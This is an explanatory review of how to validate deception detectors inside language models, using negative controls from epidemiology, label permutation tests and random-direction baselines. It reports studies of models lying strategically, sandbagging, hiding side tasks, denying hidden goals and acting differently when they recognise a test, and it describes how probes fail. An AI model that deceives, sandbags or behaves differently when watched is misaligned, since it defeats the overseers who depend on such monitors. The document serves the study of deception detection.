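# Negative controls for validating detectors of deception and misalignment inside AI models

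## What do deception detectors measure, and how can a high score mislead?

In AI safety research, a deception detector is a classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes internally while producing a response and converts them into a score. A higher score means the response is more likely to be deceptive. Researchers build these detectors because a capable model trying to deceive its developers might write text that looks just like an honest model's. However, the deceptive responses in a test set usually differ from the honest ones in other ways too, such as following different instructions or coming from scenarios that look staged. A detector can do well on the test by responding to these differences. A negative control checks for this problem using a comparison that contains the suspected side feature but no deception, so a sound detector should show no response. Epidemiologists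 also use negative controls to find hidden bias in their studies.

Lying, strategic deception and misaligned intent are different things. A model lies when it states something it believes to be false. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term strategic deception for systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. This excludes errors, hallucinations, and known falsehoods told without intent to mislead, such as an actor's lines. A model has misaligned intent when it pursues a goal its designers did not intend. It can do so without lying if nobody asks the right question, and an obedient model can lie because its user told it to. Many detectors are trained on lies that models were instructed to tell. Their builders hope the detectors will also work on strategic deception, but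 Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has reliably labeled examples of it.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called an activation. Many concepts appear to correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a labelled property, and a linear probe uses one such direction to do so.

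Write h for an activation, and give each training example a label y, which is 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest. In logistic regression the probe's estimate that the example is deceptive is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and w · h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Training consists of finding the w and b that make this quantity as small as possible, summed over all the examples:

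−Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

The first part grows when the probe is confident and wrong. The second keeps the weights small, so that the fit depends less on accidents in a few hundred examples. The difference-of-means method skips the optimisation altogether and subtracts one average from the other:

w = (mean activation of deceptive examples) − (mean activation of honest examples)

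The score is then w · h, usually with w scaled to length 1. With either method, researchers commonly average over the tokens of a response to get one detector score.

In these formulas, the vector w points toward whatever separates the two sets of examples, whether or not that is deception. If the deceptive examples happened to have longer prompts, w would point partly toward prompt length, and the score on similar data would look just as good.

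### Reading the two usual measures

Researchers mostly report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest examples higher. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working monitor needs one to decide what to flag. The second measure is therefore the false positive rate, the share of honest examples that the detector flags at a given threshold. It is paired with the catch rate, the share of deceptive examples flagged at the same threshold.

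A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most deceptive examples at a low false positive rate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that use software tools under pressure, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe catches 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. The AUROC averages over all pairs of one honest and one deceptive example, whereas the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends only on the highest-scoring 1% of honest examples. A few honest examples with very high scores therefore barely lower the AUROC, but they can push the threshold above the scores of most deceptive examples.

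### The Apollo Research probe

Most later work builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). In this study, Apollo Research trained logistic regression probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using deliberately simple data.

The main training set consists of plain factual statements. Each appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers feed the statement to the model as if it were the model's own reply, so both versions contain the same words. They discard the last five tokens, so the text breaks off before it becomes true or false, at something like "The blue whale is the". The probe then learns to predict which instruction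 preceded the text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second training set, made up of short role-play scenarios in which the main character has something definite to gain, sometimes by being honest and sometimes by misleading someone.

The tests were more elaborate than the training data. In the insider-trading scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip it may not use under company policy. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. Another test covers sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability on an evaluation. The AUROC on such data was between 0.96 and 0.999. Apollo Research set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of the answers in Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and answers unrelated to deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa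 and Irving, 2026) reports that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at that threshold. GPT-4o did about as well as the best probes just by reading the transcripts and judging whether the model had deceived.

That catch rate needs a correction. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe and could reproduce the figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens pooled across all the chat samples, while the method as described first averages each response into one score. When they set the threshold as described, the catch rate on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe still ranks responses well, because its AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, but anyone deploying it should start from the lower catch rate.

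### Which honest examples?

Apollo Research concluded that its probe might partly detect text related to deception, whether or not the text deceives anyone. The probe fired far less on Alpaca answers than on honest text about deception, and it sometimes fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier lie.

A detector's score can depend heavily on which honest examples it is tested against. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its outputs follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for ordinary chat, 4 for honest answers in scenarios about deception, and 5 for deceptive answers. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the chat and 99.6% of the deceptive answers, but also 95% of the honest answers from the same scenarios. With the same deceptive answers, the detector's AUROC is above 0.999 if the honest examples are chat, and 0.76 if they are the honest answers from the scenarios.

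Real probes can also do well on either comparison and poorly on the other. Apollo Research's role-play probe separated deceptive from honest responses well, but it could not separate deceptive responses from the control chat. For another variant, the researchers appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No" before taking activations. That variant separated deceptive responses from the control chat almost perfectly. These probes would therefore rank quite differently depending on which comparison was used.

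Comparing honest and deceptive answers to the same questions is still unfair if the answers follow different prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the instruction-trained Apollo probe on false statements by a model playing characters such as a flat-earther. When the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, the system prompt revealed the label, and the AUROC was 0.862. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained to distinguish an honest instruction from a deceptive one still separated the two instructions when applied to inserted text that made no claim and so could not be a lie.

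The deceptive examples in a test set need the same care as the honest ones. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated lies told on instruction from truthful responses almost perfectly. But it flagged 9% of the lies that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model told without instruction, and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. These uninstructed lies made up only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive responses in the smaller model's test set and 122 of 2,928 in the larger's, so the failure would barely affect a score pooled over all deceptive responses. The researchers do not think this proves the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. They may be right, but a monitor is meant to catch uninstructed lies.

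### Does the score carry over to other data?

A probe that detects deception itself should also work on kinds of deception absent from its training data. In August 2026 a researcher tested this on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using responses released by Apollo Research. The researcher trained each probe on one of three datasets (role-play, insider trading or sandbagging) and tested it on the other two. On held-out examples from the training dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model, but across the 30 tests on other datasets it was 0.468.

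The average hides some scores well below chance. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on all five models, so they usually ranked deceptive answers below honest ones. Reversing the ranking would give a decent detector, but nobody would know to reverse it without labelled sandbagging examples. A plausible cause is the difference in format, since the role-play data consist of free-flowing dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging data, even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99, which suggests a shortcut. However, the small models only processed text written by the 70-billion-parameter model, so the result does not carry over directly to Apollo Research's own probe.

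Other work also supports this. Natarajan and colleagues applied the standard Apollo recipe to Google's Gemma 2 9B and got AUROCs from 0.374 to 0.984 over ten deception datasets, with a mean of 0.689. Probes trained on each dataset's own examples reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations held enough information to sort the examples, but the single shared direction failed to do so reliably. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. The probes may be capturing the instruction, which would explain this result at least as well as Natarajan and colleagues' interpretation that they capture deceptive intent. Anthropic saw a similar drop with detectors made by fine-tuning whole models, which had an AUROC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie and roughly 0.70 to 0.75 on unfamiliar ones.

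Narrow training data explain much of this. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemma 3 models had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but that these scores collapsed when the writing style changed. Training the probes on varied styles brought the mean AUROC back up to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles they had not been trained on. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* traces the weakness to the directions that a probe weights most heavily, which appear to encode surface features of its training set. Restricting the probe to more abstract directions closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable transfer on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

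The strongest results so far come from training probes on much more varied data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples and controls for length, and trained probes on 152,980 of them. Some of the probes also draw on many layers and tokens at once. On two suites of agent tasks in which the model pursues a hidden side task, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly ahead of the best monitors that read only the agent's actions, and the first figure was still rising as they added data. The probes also detected false denials of a hidden goal in most of a group of models trained for that test. The general claim that deception probes do not transfer is therefore out of date. In the agent tasks, the honest examples include the agent's steps from the same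 run before it starts on the side task, so the hidden instruction alone cannot fully account for the high scores.

### Nuisances, and what would count as evidence

A nuisance is a feature other than the target property that correlates with it in the data and can change the detector's score. The examples above include prompt format, writing style and the wording of an instruction. Another may be evaluation awareness, which is a model's representation, stated or not, that it is being tested rather than deployed.

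In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a difference-of-means probe for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 70B, the model Apollo Research had used. They ran it on four datasets from the deception study. It classed 37% of the prompts in one set of lying scenarios as test-like, 81% in role-play, 94% in sandbagging and 100% in insider trading, and it clearly separated the Alpaca chats from these prompts. The percentages are rough because the probe is imperfect, with an AUROC of 0.816 on its benchmark. Still, they mean that a detector that responds only to staged-looking scenarios, and not to deception, could catch many deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate on Alpaca.

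A detector of tests would have a harder time separating honest and deceptive responses from the same scenario, because both occur in a test-like setting. Even so, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that pre-written conversations containing deceptive actions tended to score as more test-like on their probe than honest ones, though they call for more investigation before anyone relies on this finding. A high AUROC could therefore come from a detector of deception, a detector of tests, or a mix of the two. The open question is what evidence would show that the score follows the property the detector's builders intended.

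## What makes a comparison a valid negative control?

Laboratory scientists routinely check whether a result comes from the thing they are studying by repeating the experiment without it. To test whether a drug kills cancer cells, a biologist adds the drug, dissolved in a solvent, to one dish and the solvent alone to another. If the cells in the solvent-only dish also die, something other than the drug is killing them, and the deaths in the drug dish are no longer good evidence about the drug. The biologist can also measure something the drug cannot affect. A change there would again point to a fault in the experiment.

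A negative control for a deception detector should leave out deception. *Position* (2026), for instance, tests Apollo Research's probes on false statements that a model makes openly as a game, so the statements are false but not intended to mislead. Removing deception is easier than knowing whether the comparison has kept everything else that could raise the score. Epidemiologists have had to think hard about this problem because they mostly study people who chose their own treatments, and they cannot observe what would have happened to the same people without those treatments. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) popularised the term "negative control" in that field and set out what a valid one requires.

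### The two conditions

Epidemiologists call the suspected cause the exposure and the suspected effect the outcome. A confounder is a factor that influences both, so the two can go together even if neither causes the other. In a negative control analysis, the researcher swaps either the exposure or the outcome for a substitute and repeats the original analysis. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate the two conditions from 2010 that the substitute must meet:

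1. **No causal link.** The exposure must not affect a substitute outcome, and a substitute exposure must not affect the outcome.
2. **Shared bias structure.** The factors that could distort the original comparison must also distort the comparison with the substitute.

If there is no causal link, any association in the control analysis must come from bias or chance. The result is informative about the original study because the two analyses share the same bias structure. A coin toss would meet the causal condition, since no drug affects how a coin lands, but a patient's health doesn't affect it either, so the toss would show no association however biased the study was.

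Researchers often neglect the shared-bias condition, which they cannot test directly. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of the papers explained why the control should share the bias of the original comparison, and 43.5% did not specify which type of bias the control was meant to detect.

### The influenza vaccine study

Many studies had found that older people who get a flu vaccine are much less likely to die during the flu season than those who don't. Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, investigated how much of this gap could be due to differences in health between the two groups. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and compared the vaccinated with the unvaccinated before, during and after the flu seasons. A vaccine can't prevent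 flu deaths when there is no flu, so if the vaccine explained the gap, the gap should appear during the season and mostly vanish outside it.

The results are relative risks, meaning the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people. A value of 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Period | Death from any cause | Hospitalisation for pneumonia |
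|---|---|---|
| Before flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During flu season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After flu season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

The vaccine seemed to protect people best before the flu arrived. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy seniors were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to account for the entire association during the flu season. They also made the usual adjustment for diagnoses in people's medical records. This moved the relative risks even further from 1 in all three periods, so the records evidently did not capture the differences in health that mattered.

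Other researchers disputed whether the months outside the flu season meet the causal condition. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, reports that Hak and colleagues suggested some flu may circulate just before and after the season, and that an infection may raise the risk of death for months. The vaccine could then save some lives outside the season. However, this would not easily explain why the gap was larger before the season than during it. The review also describes a reanalysis by Wong and colleagues, who used an instrumental variable, which is a factor that makes some people more likely to get vaccinated but has no other connection to their health, so it divides them almost at random. With this method the off-season effect disappeared, as expected if bias had caused it.

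### Control outcomes and control exposures

Death before the flu season is a negative control outcome. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the confounder to both the exposure and the outcome, and the question is whether an arrow also runs from the exposure to the outcome. The control outcome has an arrow from the confounder but none from the exposure, so the exposure and the control outcome can be associated only because the confounder influences both.

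*How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses using negative controls* (Davies, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) compares patients taking varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, with patients using nicotine replacement. The varenicline patients were healthier to begin with, averaging 6.3 doctor visits in the previous year against 12.0 for the nicotine replacement patients. The control outcome was urinary tract infections, which poor health makes more likely but varenicline should not affect. A conventional analysis still found fewer infections among the varenicline patients, which suggests that it had not fully adjusted for the difference in health.

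A negative control exposure replaces the suspected cause instead. In the diagram, it has an arrow from the confounder but none to the outcome. A hypothetical example for the flu study is a tetanus booster. Health-conscious seniors may be more likely to have one, but it should hardly affect deaths in winter. If people with a booster also died less often, that would suggest bias.

A tetanus booster could still affect winter deaths, because someone who comes in for one might be offered a flu vaccine at the same visit. Under the definition in *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023), a control exposure may affect the outcome through the real exposure, as long as the researcher compares people whose real exposure is the same. In this example, the researcher would compare people with and without a booster only among those who did not get the flu vaccine, or only among those who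 did.

### Applying this to detectors

The same scheme can be applied to deception detectors by analogy. The exposure is whether a response is deceptive, and the outcome is the detector's score. If the deceptive responses in a test set come mostly from staged scenarios, evaluation awareness is the confounder to worry about.

| | Influenza study | Deception detector |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Flu vaccination | Whether the response is deceptive |
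| Outcome | Death during flu season | Detector score |
| Suspected confounder | Underlying health | Evaluation awareness |
| Control outcome | Death before flu season | Score from a probe for test-likeness |
| Control exposure | Tetanus booster (hypothetical) | Test-like or ordinary setting, with honest responses only |

An exposure control compares honest responses in test-like settings with honest responses in ordinary settings. Neither group contains deception, so a deception detector should give both groups similar scores. If the test-like group scores higher, the detector is responding to the setting or to something that comes with it.

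In the tetanus example, a booster is only correlated with good health, but a test-like setting probably causes evaluation awareness, which may change the detector's score. The no-causal-link condition therefore holds only for an ideal detector, whose score depends only on deception. The control tests whether the real detector behaves like the ideal one.

An outcome control keeps the original deceptive and honest responses but scores them with a different probe, trained to recognise test-like situations. If this probe separates the two sets, they differ in how test-like they are, and a deception detector could be using that difference. The exposure control shows whether it does.

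An outcome control also depends on what the test-likeness probe measures. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) cautions that such probes may respond to the layout of benchmark prompts, based on linear probes in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. A probe with this flaw could still be useful for detecting format differences between the deceptive and honest sets, but if it found no difference, the sets might still differ in evaluation awareness. Asking the model whether it is being tested may influence its answer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) added such a question to its prompts and found evidence in the transcripts that models took the question itself as a sign of a test. Reading activations avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged.

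The shared-bias condition matters as much for probes as for vaccines. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses negative controls for a probe meant to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions during training. The controls use text from the Pile, a large training collection that the Pythia models saw only about once, so the researchers expected no detectable sign of familiarity. The probe detected none in any of the four comparisons.

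However, in two of these comparisons, a classifier with no access to the model couldn't tell the seen and unseen texts apart either, scoring 0.490 and 0.494, where 0.5 is chance. On WikiMIA, another dataset, the same kind of classifier scored 0.856 from surface differences alone. The probe's null result on the Pile shows that it doesn't produce false positives when there is nothing to find, but not how it would react to the surface differences in WikiMIA, so the researchers gave no verdict on WikiMIA.

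### Detecting a bias and subtracting it

It is tempting to measure the bias with a negative control and subtract it from the original result. A simple model shows why this is risky. Suppose that a response's detector score is

score = a·D + b·N

where D is 1 for a deceptive response and 0 for an honest one, and N is the strength of the nuisance, here evaluation awareness. The numbers a and b are how strongly the detector responds to each. All the figures in this example are invented.

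Deceptive responses in the test set score 1.0 higher on average than honest ones. This difference, the naive contrast, equals a plus b times the difference in N between the two groups. The researcher then runs an exposure control and finds that honest responses in test-like settings score 0.6 higher than honest responses in ordinary settings. Since D is 0 for all the responses in this control, the 0.6 comes entirely from the nuisance.

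What remains for deception depends on how the nuisance difference in the control compares with the one in the original test. Let k be the control's difference divided by the original's. The nuisance then contributes 0.6/k to the naive contrast, which leaves

a = 1.0 − 0.6/k

| Nuisance difference in the control | k | Nuisance's share of the naive contrast | Left for deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the original test | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
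| Half as large | 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Twice as large | 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The same two measurements could therefore come from a detector that responds strongly to deception or from one that scores deceptive responses lower than equally test-like honest ones. Plain subtraction gives 0.4, which is correct only if k is 1. Penning de Vries and Groenwold call this assumption bias equivalence and consider it probably unrealistic. It is especially doubtful when the control and the original outcome use different scales. This is a serious problem for outcome controls, because a difference of 0.6 on a test-likeness probe doesn't correspond to any particular number of points on a deception detector.

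Detecting the bias requires much less information. In all three rows b is above zero, so even without knowing k, the researcher can conclude that the detector responds to the nuisance. To conclude that the naive contrast is too large, the researcher also needs to know that the deceptive responses in the original test were more test-like than the honest ones, but not by how much. In this example, a is positive whenever k is above 0.6. A researcher who can show that the control's nuisance difference was at least as large as the original's can therefore conclude that the detector responds to deception, but not how strongly.

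This assumes that the nuisance affects honest and deceptive responses in the same way. If test-likeness raised the score only when the model was lying, a control made up of honest responses would not detect this effect.

The flu data show how far off subtracting a bias can be. For relative risks, this means dividing by the bias. Jackson and colleagues found a relative risk of death of 0.39 before flu season, 0.56 during it and 0.74 after it. Dividing 0.56 by 0.39 gives 1.44, which would mean the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. Dividing 0.56 by 0.74 gives 0.76, which would mean it cut the risk by 24%.

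Fireman, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Influenza vaccination and mortality*, help explain the discrepancy. They analysed 115,823 deaths among older people in California. In weeks without flu, the odds ratio for death (a measure similar to relative risk) rose steadily from 0.34 in early November to 0.76 in August. The bias was therefore strongest soon after vaccination and faded over the year, so the bias during flu season differed from the bias before and after it. After adjusting for this drift, they estimated that the vaccine reduced deaths during flu season by 4.6% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 8.3%). That estimate is believable because deaths rose by only 7.8% on average while flu was circulating.

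Fireman and colleagues could do this because they had many control weeks and could trace how the bias changed. Detector researchers could similarly write honest prompts at several levels of test-likeness and plot how the score rises, but they would still need a reliable way to place the deceptive examples on the same scale. Another approach, empirical calibration, pools many negative controls to estimate how large such errors tend to be.

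Researchers sometimes subtract a control score to give different probes a common zero point, not to remove a bias. For example, Natarajan and colleagues report "control-adjusted" scores, which they get by subtracting a probe's median score on the Alpaca chats from all its other scores. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the gap between deceptive and honest responses, including any part of the gap that comes from a nuisance.

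A control can also find nothing even when the original test is biased. In the example, if k were 0.1, a bias of 0.6 in the original test would appear as only 0.06 in the control, which a small sample could easily miss. Penning de Vries and Groenwold also point out that opposing biases can cancel. For example, the honest test-like prompts might be shorter than the ordinary ones, and the detector might give shorter prompts lower scores. The effect of length could then hide the effect of test-likeness in the control, but not in the original test, where the prompts don't differ in length. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide before the analysis what they will count as a null result.

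### Where the analogy breaks down

Detector researchers can build exposure controls more easily than epidemiologists can, because they can rewrite a prompt and run the model again, while epidemiologists can't randomly assign a trait like good health. However, researchers control only the words in the prompt, and how those words affect the model's internal state is hard to predict. Editing a scenario to look less staged may also change its length or make the consequences seem more serious, and either could affect the detector's score.

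Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, showed a similar problem in language models that simulate survey respondents or customers. In one experiment, they gave a simulated user an age and a sex and had it talk to an AI agent that either praised or criticised a book. They then asked how likely the user was to read the book. In separate branches of the same conversation, they asked about things the agent could not have changed in a real person, such as race, citizenship and political party. These answers are negative control outcomes, but with several models their distribution depended on which agent the user had talked to. The two versions of the prompt had in effect produced different people, so the comparison was less like a randomised trial than it looked.

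The same experiment shows that the two conditions can conflict. For some models, the answers about demographics barely changed, even though the agent's measured effect kept shifting as the researchers specified the user in more detail. The demographic questions seem to have been too loosely related to whatever was drifting. Questions closer to the topic are more sensitive to such drift, but the conversation itself may change their answers. A test-likeness probe has the same problem, because the more closely it tracks what could mislead a deception detector, the more likely deception is to affect it too.

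Researchers can also try to change the internal state directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This comes closer to assigning evaluation awareness than rewriting a prompt does, though the adjustment may also change other things.

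A more basic problem for outcome controls is that deception may itself alter evaluation awareness. Writing a lie might lead a model to represent its situation as more likely to be a test. Nguyen and colleagues found a tentative link between deceptive actions and test-likeness, which would fit this explanation. If deception does have this effect, the test-likeness probe can separate deceptive from honest responses even when their prompts are equally realistic. The control then fails the causal condition, and subtracting its result would remove part of the detector's response to deception.

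Timing can partly solve this problem. Davies and colleagues suggest using events from before the treatment as control outcomes, such as a diagnosis in the six months before the first prescription, because a drug cannot affect earlier events. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at the end of the prompt cannot depend on the words of the response. A researcher could therefore measure test-likeness at that point, before the model has written anything deceptive. However, the model may already be preparing to deceive by then, which could affect those activations.

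## What do shuffled labels and random directions rule out?

Researchers were testing probes on meaningless labels years before anyone trained one to detect deception. They were worried because a probe has thousands of adjustable weights but often only a few hundred training examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) notes that a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 training examples will fit those examples perfectly whether or not they contain any signal. Controls that use random labels or random directions measure how well a probe scores when there is nothing to find.

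### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Such a probe might succeed because the activations encode grammar, or because it has memorised which words are nouns. To measure memorisation alone, they built a control task:

1. Give every distinct word a random label from the same 45 part-of-speech tags.
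2. Keep that label wherever the word occurs. If "dog" draws the adverb tag, every "dog" in the training and test text is an adverb.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict the random labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising a word and recalling its label.

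| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large multilayer probe learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the activations encode grammar. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise their labels.

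In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the distinction between a probe that reads information encoded in the activations and one that memorises the labelling task. In their view, probing estimates how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. If a probe can predict the label from the activations, they contain that information, and a more powerful probe estimates the amount better. They also argued against penalising memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising words. Their alternative, the control function, keeps the labels and removes information from the activations, for example by replacing each word's activation with a fixed vector that ignores the surrounding sentence. By this measure, BERT, another early model, carried more information about parts of speech than fixed word vectors in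 only five of eleven languages.

The two criteria are closely related in theory, but the experimental support is weaker. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, proved that if both use the probe's training loss and the randomisation is perfect, their errors differ only by terms that don't matter for choosing a probe. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, however, the rank correlation between the two criteria was only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlated about as weakly.

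Control tasks are hard to apply to deception. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that they suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to use them for whole sentences. Memorising a word's label can help a probe because words recur in the test text, but responses to prompts seldom recur. Researchers therefore now tend to shuffle labels across examples, even when they keep the older terms. *Inside the Loop* (2026), for instance, reports selectivity as its main measure but calculates it from shuffled labels. A low score on this control no longer shows that a probe memorises poorly, because even a probe with a huge capacity for memorisation scores about 50% on new examples with random labels.

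### Shuffling the labels

In a label permutation test, the researcher keeps the activations and the number of deceptive and honest labels, but reassigns the labels at random. The researcher then retrains the probe, records its score on held-out examples and repeats this many times. The p-value estimates how often meaningless labels would do as well as the real ones:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

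The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, and it limits how small p can be. With 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the real AUROC is 0.99 and no shuffle gets above 0.6. That is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and if a single shuffle matches the real score, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) gives two examples from probes on models of brain recordings, each with 100 shuffles. A probe that told Alzheimer's patients from healthy people scored 0.860. No shuffle matched it, so p was 1/101, or 0.0099. A probe that told Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia scored 0.670. Nine shuffles did at least as well, so p was 0.099, even though the score looks comfortably above chance.

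The shuffling also has to account for how the data are grouped. If a dataset contains several near-copies of each scenario, shuffling their labels one by one breaks up labels that come in blocks, and the shuffled scores may then vary too little. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) avoids this by drawing one random relabelling per scenario and applying it to all the examples in that scenario.

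### Correcting for the search over layers

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best one, which can score well above chance by luck. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether medical answers were correct. With shuffled labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer for one combination of model and writing style reached 0.622. Probes trained on the real labels scored between 0.710 and 0.770, which is still clearly higher, but a score of 0.62 would not have stood out from the shuffled-label results.

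Suppose a model has 30 layers and the probe at each layer has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but it is hard to know by how much. To correct for this, the researcher repeats the search in every permutation, shuffling the labels once, retraining the probe at every layer with those labels, and keeping only the best score. The researcher then compares the best real score with the best shuffled scores.

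Each permutation must use the same shuffle at every layer. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) explains that separate shuffles would destroy the correlation between neighbouring layers, which the test needs to preserve. Any other choice that depends on the labels must also be repeated inside every permutation. *Same Evidence, Different Target*, for example, does this for regularisation strength, the λ in the probe's training formula.

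Another option is to calculate a p-value for each layer and apply a stricter threshold. With 21 layers, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/21, or about 0.0024, which takes at least 419 shuffles. Each layer also needs its own set of shuffled results, because their spread can differ between layers. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), the spread was widest at layers where the activations vary along only a few directions.

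### Random directions

A random-direction baseline keeps the labels and replaces the probe's weights with random numbers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used one to check a probe for evaluation awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The probe was tested on 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark and 100 from real user conversations. Its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of every model, over ten random seeds.

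Random directions average an AUROC of about 0.5 on any dataset, because reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2 and both versions are equally likely to come up. The spread of individual scores around that average is more useful. Heidari and colleagues report a narrow spread, which makes it unlikely that an arbitrary direction would match their probe. But they chose the probe's best layer after looking at all of them and did not give the random directions the same advantage.

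Ten random directions are also very few. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.814 for a similar probe at its best layer, while ten random directions averaged 0.476 (standard deviation 0.102). The gap is more than three standard deviations, but with ten draws the p-value formula cannot give a value below 1/11. Random directions need no training, so drawing a thousand takes little computation.

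On some datasets, the scores of random directions vary widely. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, altered a year in each of 176 biographies and asked a model to break the text into separate claims. Sometimes the model restored the true year from memory. Yen then tested whether a probe trained on other conflicts between a text and a model's memory could tell 108 restored years from 62 copied ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 at the last layer, where 95% of random directions scored between 0.09 and 0.91. At another layer the probe scored 0.91, which was within the range for random directions there.

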